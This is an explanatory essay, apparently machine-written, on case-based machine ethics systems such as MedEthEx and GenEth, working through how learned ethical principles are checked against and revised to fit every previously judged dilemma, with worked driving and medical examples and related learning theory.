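# Keeping Revised Ethical Principles Consistent with Every Case Already Judged

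## Cases, verdicts and the principles learned from them

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build ethics into machines' decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identified 48 machine ethics systems in the literature. Some apply rules that a designer took from an ethical theory. Others learn from examples. Ethicists judge which of two actions is better in a particular dilemma, and a program generalizes their judgments into a written principle. Eventually the principle gets a new dilemma wrong, and someone has to revise it. The revised principle is usually required to still give the agreed answer in every dilemma the ethicists have already judged.

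Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have worked on systems of this kind since the mid-2000s. Their work began with a gap in the moral theory of W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given situation, beyond consulting one's intuition. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) proposed learning the procedure from dilemmas on which ethicists agree. They had already programmed a simpler theory, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and displeasure, but rejected it as a complete account because most ethicists think it permits violating individual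 rights whenever doing so yields the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure.

Their first case-based system, MedEthEx (2006), handles one medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respect for the patient's autonomy. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus.

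GenEth, the successor, infers duties instead of starting with a fixed list. An ethicist enters a dilemma and names its ethically relevant features, and the program infers a duty to maximize or minimize each one (Anderson and Anderson, *GenEth*, 2014). A longer journal article, also titled *GenEth*, followed in 2018. The principles are meant for use in machines as well as for study. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers connected GenEth to a simulator for small humanoid Nao robots, where a principle covering eight ethical features was used to choose among six actions, such as recharging, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer.

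Both systems learn only from cases on which experts agree, so every dilemma in the training set has one agreed answer. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that declining to act is also a moral choice, and that it gives up any good the machine would have done.

### How a dilemma becomes a case

GenEth's worked example is a car with an automated control that can take over from the driver. Five duties apply, in this order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to persons. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive for satisfying the duty and negative for violating it. Numbers farther from zero mean a greater degree of satisfaction or violation, and zero means the duty is not involved.

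Suppose there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane that is clear. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 0). Leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Either way the car avoids the object and leaves its lane, so the actions differ only in their effect on the driver's autonomy. The ethicists' verdict, their judgment of which action is ethically preferable, is to leave the driver in control.

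The duty differentials are the first action's scores minus the second's, and they show how much more or less the first action satisfies each duty. With the preferred action first, the differentials are (0, 0, 2, 0, 0), which is the positive case. Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), for which the correct answer is that the first action is *not* preferable. Each verdict therefore supplies two training examples. The case record contains all the cases judged so far and their verdicts.

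The subtraction discards the actions' absolute scores, so a dilemma in which both actions cause a collision can have the same differentials as one in which neither does. The program then treats the two as the same case. Ethicists who think the difference matters have to express it as another feature or a different score.

### Principles, clauses and coverage

A principle, in this format, is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on every duty differential. A clause holds for a pair of actions when the pair meets all of its bounds. The principle returns "the first action is preferable" when at least one clause holds. In symbols, with Δd₁ to Δdₙ for the differentials and v₁ to vₙ for the bounds, a clause has the form

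Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ

and the principle joins its clauses with "or". A bound set at the lowest possible value excludes nothing, so that duty plays no part in the clause.

A principle covers a case if it returns "the first action is preferable" for it. It is complete if it covers every positive case in the record, and consistent if it covers no negative case in the record. (In ordinary speech "consistent" would do for both, but the two can fail separately and call for opposite repairs.)

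MedEthEx is small enough to check by hand. Its learned principle has four clauses, with the differentials in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

1. at least (−4, −4, 3)
2. at least (−1, −3, −1)
3. at least (1, −4, −2)
4. at least (−4, 3, −2)

The program derived them from these four judged cases.

| The patient refuses | Verdict | Positive case | Covered by | Negative case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
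| a probably life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | accept | (−4, −4, 3) | clause 1 | (4, 4, −3) |
| a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of untrue rumours | accept | (0, −2, 2) | clause 2 | (0, 2, −2) |
| chemotherapy that would add some months, in the false belief that he has no cancer | try again | (2, 2, −2) | clause 3 | (−2, −2, 2) |
| simple surgery that could transform his life, out of depression | try again | (0, 4, −2) | clause 4 | (0, −4, 2) |

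The principle is complete, because every positive case meets all the bounds of some clause, and consistent, because every negative case misses at least one bound in each clause. For example, (0, 2, −2) falls short on autonomy in clauses 1 and 2, on nonmaleficence in clause 3 and on beneficence in clause 4. Under this principle, the professional should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if accepting it would bring any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle, learned from four cases, also gave the right answer in the other 14 that the dilemma allows. That is encouraging, though the project's ethicist helped to supply both the answers used for learning and those used for checking.

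A principle is complete and consistent only relative to a record of judged cases. Clause 2 also covers (0, 0, 0), so MedEthEx's principle will prefer whichever of two equally good actions comes first. This is consistent with every case in the record. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* shows the same problem with a single duty. From a positive case of +2 and a negative case of −2, their program learns the bound Δd ≥ −1, which is correct for both cases but wrong for a tie. Once ties are added to the record as negative cases, the bound has to rise to 1. The rule Δd = 2 would have avoided the problem, but it would not cover an action that is better by 1. A looser principle covers more cases that the ethicists haven't judged, and some of those verdicts will be wrong, which is why the Andersons call them provisional.

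### Learning the clauses

Inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that outputs logical rules, produces such principles. The learner receives positive and negative examples of a relation (here, "is ethically preferable to"), any useful background knowledge, and a restriction on the form of the rules. It then searches for rules in that form that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If a candidate misses a positive example, the learner generalizes it, for example by adding a clause. If it covers a negative example, the learner specializes it, for example by tightening a condition. GenEth starts with a principle that covers every case and raises the lower bounds until it covers no negative cases, adding a clause whenever this also excludes a positive case.

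Adding up weighted duties cannot reproduce the verdicts in all four medical cases. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b), and the chemotherapy case requires n + b > a. Together they give 3a > 4a, so a must be negative, meaning that respecting a patient's wishes would count against an action. But the remaining two cases require a > b and 2b > a, which together make a positive. Clauses can express the pattern in these verdicts, in which autonomy prevails when the refusal is fully autonomous and yields to quite modest harms when it is not. Anderson and Anderson add two practical reasons for choosing clauses: agreed ethical cases are scarce, while statistical methods usually need many, and people can read the rules.

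### The revision task

The clearest formal statement of the revision problem comes from outside ethics. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2014), in *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, wanted programs that recognize events such as two people fighting from low-level observations in video, and that improve as more footage comes in. Their definition carries over with little change. Say that a principle *fits* a set of cases if it is complete and consistent over that set. Then:

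Given a principle P that fits the case record E, and a set of new cases w, the task is to find a principle P′ that fits both the old and new cases, E ∪ w.

The coverage constraint requires P′ to fit all of E ∪ w. A learner that fits w but only most of E has failed. Not all revision methods attempt full coverage. Katzouris and colleagues describe earlier work that revised rules against a recent, user-chosen subset of the examples, whereas their own algorithm, ILED, accounts for all of them. The Andersons aimed from the beginning for MedEthEx's principle to give the right answer, after each training step, for the new case and all previous ones.

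Whether a suitable P′ exists depends on the verdicts. If a clause made of lower bounds covers a case, it also covers any case that is at least as high on every duty. Suppose two judged cases, written as positive cases p and q, have a sum of zero or less on every duty. Then the negative case of q is at least as high as p on every duty, so any clause that covers p also wrongly covers the negative case of q, and no principle can fit the record. If every pair, including each case paired with itself, has a sum above zero on at least one duty, a fitting principle can be built by writing one clause per case, with that case's own differentials as the bounds.

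GenEth checks for two kinds of contradiction. In one, the preferred action does no better than the alternative on any duty. In the other, two cases have identical features and degrees but opposite verdicts. When GenEth finds a contradiction, it prompts the user to change a verdict, add a feature or widen the range of scores. In a test on medication reminders, a drug offered one patient a small benefit and another a considerable one. The user had given both benefits the same score, although the verdicts differed, and removed the contradiction by extending the scale from ±1 to ±2. But two cases can conflict without being identical. With two duties, verdicts of (1, −2) and (−1, 1) add up to (0, −1), and no list of lower-bound clauses is consistent with both.

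The formal statement also does not require P′ to resemble P. Many different principles may fit the same record, and they may give different verdicts on every case outside it. The definition also takes the labels as given. In event recognition, these are annotations of what happened on a video, but an ethical verdict is a judgment that the people who made it may come to think was wrong.

### Why past verdicts should bind

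One reason to accept the coverage constraint is the old requirement to treat like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, in setting out the case for principles, says that moral judgment must meet some standard of consistency if it is a rational enterprise. Anderson and Anderson hold that when two cases have the same ethically relevant features to the same degree, an action cannot be right in one and its counterpart wrong in the other. A revised principle that reversed an earlier answer, when neither the features nor the experts' opinion had changed, would treat like cases differently over time. The argument is only as good as the descriptions of the cases, because cases count as alike here when somebody has given their features the same scores.

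Consistency with judged cases also matters for justifying decisions. Dennis and Fisher note that GenEth can explain a choice by stating how two options compared on the ethical features and pointing to the relevant part of its principle. Anderson and Anderson trace the justification further, from the clause to the judged cases behind it, so that a robot's decision to notify a doctor rests on particular dilemmas that ethicists considered. Revision breaks this link if the new clause no longer covers the case it came from, because nobody can then honestly cite that case to support it.

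Keeping past answers also helps the people who use the system. A nurse who has learned when a care robot will call the doctor arranges her work around it, so an update that changes the answer in a familiar situation without warning can do harm, even if the new answer is better in the abstract. However, this argument supports keeping past answers whether or not they were correct, which is worrying ethically even if it is useful to the nurse.

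Anyone who maintains such a principle faces several practical questions. How can they check that a revised principle fits every recorded verdict? If it doesn't, should they repair the clauses that failed or learn a new principle from all the cases? Would the same dilemmas in a different order have produced a different principle? And if every revision must agree with all earlier verdicts, does the first panel of ethicists permanently decide every question, including those it never considered?

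## Testing a principle against the whole case record

If the record is short, anyone can check a principle against it with pencil and paper, as with MedEthEx's four cases. The procedure is:

1. Write every case in the record in terms of the current duties and the current range of scores.
2. Run the principle on each positive case, and list the ones it doesn't cover as omissions.
3. Run it on each negative case, and list the ones it covers as wrong inclusions.
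4. Next to each case, write down which clause covered it.

A principle is complete if it makes no omissions and consistent if it makes no wrong inclusions. Both checks are needed because a principle with no clauses covers nothing and so always passes the consistency check, while GenEth's starting principle covers everything and so always passes the completeness check. Together, the two checks sort each judged case into one of four results.

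| Positive case | Negative case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| covered | not covered | agrees with the verdict |
| not covered | not covered | silent: no preference either way (omission) |
| covered | covered | two-way: each action is preferable to the other (wrong inclusion) |
| not covered | covered | reversed: the opposite of the verdict (both errors) |

If a principle reverses the ethicists' judgment of a case, a machine that follows it will take the action they rejected. If the principle favors neither action or favors both, the machine's choice depends on some other rule.

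Step 1 is easy to get wrong because the duties change as the record grows. Anderson and Anderson describe one of GenEth's medication examples, in which the user entered a case with harm as its only feature and a later case introduced the patient's autonomy. The program then prompted the user to reconsider the earlier case, and the user decided that autonomy had been at stake there too. If the maintainer just fills in zeros for a new duty in earlier cases, the test will run, but on descriptions that nobody has checked.

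Old bounds also need care when the range of a duty's differentials widens. If the differentials run from −2 to 2, a lower bound of −2 excludes nothing. If a later case extends the range to −4, the same bound starts to exclude cases, although nobody meant it as a condition. It is safer to record explicitly that there is no bound than to store a number.

### GenEth's driving cases

The assisted-driving example has six cases, and the first is the lane change described earlier. The differentials are in the same order as before: collision, lane, autonomy, speed, and harm.

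| Case | Situation | Verdict | Positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | The driver starts to brake for a hay bale, can't change lanes, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
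| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | The driver is about to hit a person, can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

From case 1 alone, GenEth learns a principle with a single condition, autonomy ≥ −1. This principle violates both halves of the coverage constraint on case 2. It omits the positive case, whose autonomy differential of −2 is below the bound. It wrongly includes the negative case, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), whose autonomy differential is 2, so a car following the principle would leave the drifting driver in control.

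GenEth, which starts its search afresh after each new case, replaces the principle with

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1.

The clause that has only a lane condition covers case 2, and the longer clause covers case 1. Neither clause covers either negative case. The case (0, 0, −2, 0, 0) falls short on autonomy in the longer clause and on lane in the shorter one, and (0, −2, 2, 0, 0) falls short on lane in both.

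Case 3 requires no change to the principle. Its positive case scores 0 on lane and 2 on autonomy, so the longer clause covers it, while the negative case, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2), misses both clauses. But the principle gets this answer without any condition on speed or harm, the two duties that make the case interesting. It would also leave the driver in control if there were no passenger and no hospital, as case 5 shows. Checking the answer doesn't show whether it rests on the right feature, which is a reason to write down the covering clause as well.

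Case 4 does need a change. The positive case scores −2 on autonomy and 0 on lane, so both clauses miss it. The negative case, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), meets the longer clause, because nothing in the principle limits harm. So this case is reversed too. (If somebody had carried over a harm bound of −2 from the narrower range, the negative case would have missed it, and the test would have reported only an omission.) GenEth's new principle has three clauses:

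- lane ≥ 1
- lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3
- collision ≥ 1

The collision clause covers case 4, and the new bound on harm excludes its negative case. The results for the other three cases are still correct. The table below shows the results of applying each successive principle to all six cases, including those GenEth had not yet seen.

| Learned from | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
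|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| case 1 | agrees | reversed | agrees | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| cases 1–2 or 1–3 | agrees | agrees | agrees | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| cases 1–4 | agrees | agrees | agrees | agrees | reversed | reversed |
| cases 1–6 | agrees | agrees | agrees | agrees | agrees | agrees |

### What a passing principle can still get wrong

The four-case principle passes the test on every case GenEth had been given, but under it the car does not take control from a driver who is about to hit a person. The positive case of case 6, (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), satisfies none of the three clauses. The negative case, (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), satisfies the middle clause, whose bound on harm is −3. GenEth raises a bound only as far as it must to exclude the negative cases on record, and the only negative case it had to exclude on harm had a value of −4. The principle therefore allows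 any harm less severe than −4, and no case on record contradicted this.

The scores also contributed to the reversed verdict. Case 4, in which another vehicle may run into the car, has a harm differential of 4, while hitting a pedestrian has a differential of only 2. If the ethicists had scored the pedestrian case as severely as the hay bale case, the four-case principle would have given no verdict on it instead of a reversed one. Hitting the pedestrian also doesn't count under the duty to prevent collisions, which Anderson and Anderson take to concern damage to vehicles. Rerunning the record can't reveal a doubtful score, because the test takes the scores as given.

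With all six cases, GenEth produces five clauses:

- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

This principle covers all six positive cases and none of the negative ones. Step 4 shows that the fourth clause corresponds to case 5 and the fifth to case 1. The published account swaps them, a small error that matters if a machine is supposed to justify an action by citing the case behind a clause.

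Nobody judged the comparison (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), in which one action does better at preventing a collision and the other at staying in lane. The collision clause holds, so the first action is preferable. With the actions swapped, the differentials are (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the lane clause holds, and the other action is preferable. Anderson and Anderson's starting principle returns true for every pair, which they interpret as making all actions equally preferable. On that reading, this comparison is a tie. The ethicists might agree, but they would more likely want the car to avoid the collision. The record has no case in which these two duties conflict.

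The six-case principle usually gives two-way answers like this. The scores in the six cases allow differentials from −4 to 4 for collision, speed and harm and from −2 to 2 for lane and autonomy, giving 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 possible comparisons. The principle returns true in both directions for 12,995 of them, or 71%. Some of these are plainly not ties. If two actions are equal except that one keeps to the lane better by one degree, the differentials are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The lane clause covers that comparison, and the last clause covers the swapped one, (0, −1, 0, 0, 0). The principle therefore treats an action as equal to one that is worse in one respect and better in none. The percentage gives an idea of how much six verdicts leave undecided, but it isn't an error rate, because many of the 18,225 combinations would rarely come up on a road.

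The ties also break transitivity, which GenEth's method relies on. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, so that a machine can sort its possible actions and choose the best. Suppose action A scores (0, 0, −1, 0, 0), action B scores (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) and action C scores (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The principle returns true for A over B, because of the lane clause, and for B over C, because of the collision clause. For A over C the differentials are (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), which is the negative case of case 1, and the principle correctly returns false. If a sorting program starts with the list A, B, C and compares only neighbours, it will leave the order unchanged and choose A, which overrides the driver for no benefit. The problem can't arise in the driving dilemma, which has only two actions, but it can arise for a robot that ranks six.

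A maintainer can find faults of this kind by running the principle on every possible comparison and asking the ethicists about the suspicious answers. A computer can run the comparisons quickly at this size. GenEth does something similar on a smaller scale. It prompts the user for cases in which the opposite action is preferable, and for cases involving duties or combinations of duties that the principle doesn't yet mention.

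### Why the constraint needs a preference for general principles

A bare list of the judged cases also passes the test. It returns true for the six positive cases and false for everything else, so it makes no omissions or wrong inclusions, but it is no help with a seventh case. A principle meant to guide a machine in new situations has to do more than cover the cases already judged.

Learning theory gives a reason to restrict the choice of principles. A fixed principle that is wrong on 30% of cases has a 0.7⁴ chance, about 24%, of getting four randomly drawn cases right. And a learner doesn't test one fixed principle: it searches through many for one that fits, so the more principles it can choose from, the likelier it is to find a bad one that fits by luck. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues give the known upper bound on how many random examples are enough for a learner that always fits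 its data. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the number needed grows no faster than

(1/ε) ln(1/δ) + (d/ε) ln(1/ε),

where d measures the variety of rules open to the learner: it is the size of the largest set of cases on which those rules can give every possible pattern of answers. For a learner that may output any list of cases, d is as large as the number of possible cases, and fitting the data gives no assurance at all about new ones. With a narrow class of rules, d is small and a good fit means something. The guarantee also assumes that the examples come at random from the situations the principle will face, whereas GenEth's users pick their cases by hand and often look for awkward ones. So the formula is a reason to prefer a restricted class, and not a way to certify a principle learned from six cases.

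GenEth favors the most general principle that passes. Anderson and Anderson report that a decision tree built from the same driving cases covers fewer examples outside the training set and is harder to read than GenEth's principle.

Case 6 shows a drawback of generality, because GenEth's general principle gave the wrong answer about the pedestrian. A cautious learner could have written one clause for each of the first four cases, using that case's own differentials as the bounds. Its principle would have passed the same test but given no answer about the pedestrian. Giving no answer is safer only if the machine has a sensible default, and the pedestrian is no better off if the car's default is to leave the driver in control.

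Another option is to prefer shorter principles, which would also rule out long lists. The six driving cases need at least four clauses. Any clause loose enough to cover two of cases 1, 2, 5 and 6 also covers (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), the negative case of case 1, in which the car takes control for no reason, so each of those four cases needs its own clause. Four clauses are also enough, because GenEth's collision clause is redundant on this record. The actions differ on collisions only in case 4, which the harm clause also covers.

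But dropping the collision clause would be a bad idea. Consider a car that can avoid an obstacle only by leaving its lane, with differentials (2, −2, 0, 0, 0) for swerving over staying. GenEth's five clauses return true both for swerving over staying and for staying over swerving, which is unhelpful. The four remaining clauses return true only for staying in lane and hitting the obstacle. The shorter principle passes the test but is clearly worse. Preferring short principles is a sensible way to avoid mere lists of cases, but applied strictly, it removes any clause that no recorded case yet requires.

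### The cost of finding a short principle

Finding the shortest principle that fits can also be hard. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant (1988) studied formulas with at most k clauses joined by "or", where each clause requires certain yes-or-no features to be present or absent. They proved that, for any fixed k of 2 or more, deciding whether some such formula covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones is NP-hard. (No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.) The theorem still holds if clauses can only require features to be present. Such clauses are the closest to GenEth's, because a lower bound on a two-valued feature either excludes nothing or requires the feature.

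The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to colour a set of items with k colours so that no group on a given list is all one colour. Pitt and Valiant give each item its own feature and a positive example that has every feature except that one. For each listed group, they add a negative example that lacks only its members' features. A clause that covers the positive examples of a whole group can't require any of those features, so it also covers the group's negative example. Each clause therefore acts as a colour, and k clauses are enough exactly when k colours are. The count of four for the driving cases used the same reasoning, since each of cases 1, 2, 5 and 6 clashes with the other three and so needs its own clause.

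Settling for a fairly short principle doesn't necessarily help. Pitt and Valiant also showed that, when k is at least 4, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn k-clause formulas, even if its answer may use up to 2k − 3 clauses. A ten-clause formula, for example, would be hard to learn even if the answer could have 17 clauses. This result rests on the standard but unproved assumption that randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that hardness results in this area generally depend on presuming that some computational problem is intractable.

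None of this is an obstacle for a principle with five duties and six cases. The theorem concerns the worst case as the number of features grows while the number of clauses stays fixed, and it allows any mixture of positive and negative examples. In GenEth's records every negative case mirrors a positive one, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, though there is no obvious reason why mirroring should make a large search easy. Finding some principle that fits is easy, because one clause per case is enough whenever the verdicts can be fitted at all. It is harder to fit every case while keeping the principle within a tight length limit. A maintainer with dozens of duties and hundreds of cases should expect to use a method that finds a reasonably short principle without proving it the shortest.

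Pitt and Valiant avoid this difficulty by changing the form of the rules. Any formula with k clauses joined by "or" is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each offering at most k alternatives. For example, "(A and B) or (C and D)" becomes "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". Rules in this form can be learned efficiently. The drawback for machine ethics is that every positive case must then satisfy every condition, and a robot has no clause specific to a particular case that it could cite as its reason.

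### Learners that ignore some of the data

The coverage constraint, which has looked too weak so far, can also be too strong. A learner forced to fit all its data at every step may learn less than one free to ignore some of it. *Ignoring Data May be the Only Way to Learn Efficiently* (Wiehagen and Zeugmann, 1994) discusses learners that receive an endless stream of correct examples and may keep changing their answer, provided they eventually settle on a right one. In the paper, a learner is consistent if each of its answers fits all the examples it has received so far.

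Wiehagen and Zeugmann start from a theorem, announced by the mathematician Barzdin in 1974, that some collections of computable functions can be learned in this way but not by a consistent learner, whose every answer must fit the data seen so far. In the proof, each function is a sequence of numbers in which the last entry of 2 or more is the index of a program that generates the whole sequence. A learner can name the program given by the latest such entry and will end up right, though many of its earlier answers won't fit the data and some of the programs it names may never finish running. A consistent learner can't use this method, because there is no general way to check whether a program will produce the values already seen. For any such learner, Wiehagen and Zeugmann construct a function in the collection that makes it keep changing its answer forever.

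They then found the same effect in a problem where checking is always possible. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, and it generates every string formed by replacing the variables with non-empty strings. The pattern ax₁x₂b, for example, generates aabbb but not aabba. The learner sees strings labelled as belonging or not belonging to an unknown pattern and has to find the pattern. A consistent learner can do this, but not in polynomial time unless P = NP. An inconsistent learner can do it in polynomial time by ignoring everything except the shortest strings that belong, though most of its intermediate answers conflict with examples it has already received. Their *Learning and Consistency* (1995) studied a wider range of consistent learners and found that none was universally powerful. Stein's *Consistent Polynomial Identification in the Limit* (1998) showed in an abstract setting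 that the gap in the amount of computation needed by consistent and inconsistent learners for the same problem can be arbitrarily large.

Little of this carries over to ethical principles of the GenEth kind. The result about patterns depends on the difficulty of checking whether a string belongs to a pattern, whereas checking whether a principle covers a case takes at most one comparison per duty per clause. Wiehagen and Zeugmann point out that where such checks are quick, any polynomial-time learner can be converted into one that is consistent, still runs in polynomial time and learns at least as much. They conjecture that inconsistent learners could still be much faster on some of these problems. So a maintainer who insists on full coverage may need more computing time, but this theory gives no reason to think that insisting on it would prevent them from finding a good principle. The theory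 also assumes that every label is correct, so it doesn't cover records with contradictory verdicts.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Rerunning the record can't show whether a principle works on new cases, or whether anyone outside the project accepts the verdicts. Anderson and Anderson tried to test both with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compared ethicists' answers with GenEth's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and three or four did on the other 11.

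Of the 28 questions, 17 (about 60%) were training cases. The questions included all six driving cases from training and only two new ones about driving. On a training case, a principle that passes the record test must return the recorded verdict, so an outside ethicist's agreement is evidence for the verdict but not evidence of how well the principle generalizes. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions.

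The generalization evidence from outsiders therefore comes from 44 answers to 11 new dilemmas. The overall score doesn't show how many of those answers agreed with the system. It could be anywhere from 61%, if all 17 disagreements fell on the new dilemmas, to 100%, if none did. A coin toss would agree about 50% of the time. Disagreements on training questions would be worrying for another reason, since an ethicist would be rejecting a verdict that every later principle has to preserve.

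Anderson and Anderson call the result promising and think they could improve it by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethically relevant features more. That would probably raise the score, but it would also weaken the test, because an outside ethicist contributes partly by noticing features that the system's description of the dilemma left out.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim argue that moral intuitions respond to irrelevant details of a situation and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, so full agreement would not satisfy them either. Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions. Still, five people trained in the same discipline may all make the same mistakes, which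 a test of agreement can't detect.

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) recommend verification instead, which means designing a system so that its decisions rest on explicit norms that people can inspect. GenEth's principles are easy to inspect because they are short and readable. One clause of the six-case driving principle, for example, requires only a better lane score, so the principle returns "preferable" for an action that keeps the car in its lane, however much harm that action does. None of the eight driving questions in the Ethical Turing Test sets staying in lane against harm to a person, but anyone who reads the clause can see the problem.

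## Repairing the current principle

Incremental repair changes only the parts of a principle that fail on the new case. Loosening or adding a clause covers a positive case the principle missed, and tightening a clause excludes a negative case it wrongly covered.

Loosening or tightening a clause can break only one half of the coverage constraint. A loosened clause still covers every case it covered before, so the repairer needs to recheck only the stored negative cases. A tightened clause covers no new cases, so only the stored positive cases need rechecking. This shortcut works for principles made of lower bounds, but not for rules with "unless" conditions.

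### INTHELEX's procedure

INTHELEX is an inductive logic programming system from the University of Bari that takes in one example at a time. Di Mauro, Esposito and colleagues (2005), in *Avoiding Order Effects in Incremental Learning*, describe how it repairs its rules. When the rules don't cover a new positive case, the program goes through these steps:

1. Choose a clause and generalize it as little as possible, so that it also covers the new case.
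2. Test the result on all the stored negative cases, and adopt it if it covers none of them.
3. Otherwise, try another clause.
4. If no clause can be generalized safely, turn the new case itself into a clause and test that on the stored negative cases.
5. If that fails too, list the case as an exception.

When the rules cover a negative case, the program looks for one or more conditions that exclude this case but no stored positive case, and adds them to a clause that covers it. If it finds none, it tries adding an "unless" condition, which must be true of the negative case and of no stored positive case. If that also fails, it again resorts to an exception.

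INTHELEX works on logical descriptions of objects and relations, but its procedure can also be used with GenEth's lower bounds. The smallest generalization of a clause lowers only the bounds that the new case falls below, setting each to the case's value. The table below applies the procedure to the six driving cases. Each clause lists its bounds in the usual order: collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm.

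| Case | Repair | New or changed clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the case becomes the first clause | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | generalizing the first clause would cover (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), so the case becomes a clause | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | the first clause gets a lower bound on speed | (0, 0, 2, −2, 0) |
| 4 | no clause can be generalized safely, so the case becomes a clause | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | the same | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
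| 6 | the clause from case 4 gets lower bounds on collision and harm | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

The final principle has four clauses, the fewest that can fit this record, and no exceptions. None of the revisions leading to it reversed a verdict. After four cases, GenEth's principle gave the wrong answer about the pedestrian, while this one gave no answer.

However, this principle seldom gives an answer. Of the 18,225 possible comparisons, it favors one action in 3,410 and neither in the other 14,815 (81%). It favors neither even when the only difference is that one action keeps to the lane one degree better. GenEth's six-case principle instead gave too many two-way answers, because GenEth starts from a principle that covers everything, while INTHELEX's procedure starts with narrow clauses and loosens them only when it must.

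### How a repair ends in an exception

The driving cases never forced the procedure to tighten a clause. Three invented verdicts about a care robot show what can happen when it has to. The duties are, in order, preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The ethicists first judge that the robot should intervene when this prevents considerable harm but slightly reduces autonomy, (2, 0, −1). They then judge that it should also intervene when this provides a considerable benefit but slightly reduces autonomy, (0, 2, −1). The procedure merges these two verdicts into one clause with the bounds (0, 0, −1), which covers neither of the stored negative cases.

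The third verdict is that a small gain on both duties does not justify the intervention. The positive case is (−1, −1, 1), which gets its own clause, and the negative case is (1, 1, −1), which the merged clause covers. Raising the lower bound on harm or benefit enough to exclude the negative case would lose one of the first two verdicts, and raising the bound on autonomy would lose both. An "unless" condition doesn't help either. In this format it amounts to an upper bound, which penalizes an action for satisfying a duty too well, and any upper bound that excludes a gain of 1 also excludes a gain of 2. So the program lists (1, 1, −1) as an exception.

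With the exception, the principle matches all three verdicts but gives absurd results in similar cases. It rejects an intervention that scores (1, 1, −1) and approves one that scores (1, 0, −1), which does less good and is no better in any other way. It even approves (0, 0, −1), an intervention that restricts the patient without any benefit.

The merge caused the problem, and nothing in the record prevented it. The ethicists' verdicts were consistent, because a principle with one clause per case fits all three. If the maintainer had stored (0, 0, −1) as a negative case at the start, the program would have kept two separate clauses and never needed the exception. In the driving record, the negative case of case 1, in which the car takes control for no reason, blocked every bad generalization. The maintainer can easily add one such case for each duty before learning starts, provided the ethicists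 confirm that an action that is worse on that duty and equal on the others is not preferable.

### How many old cases to keep

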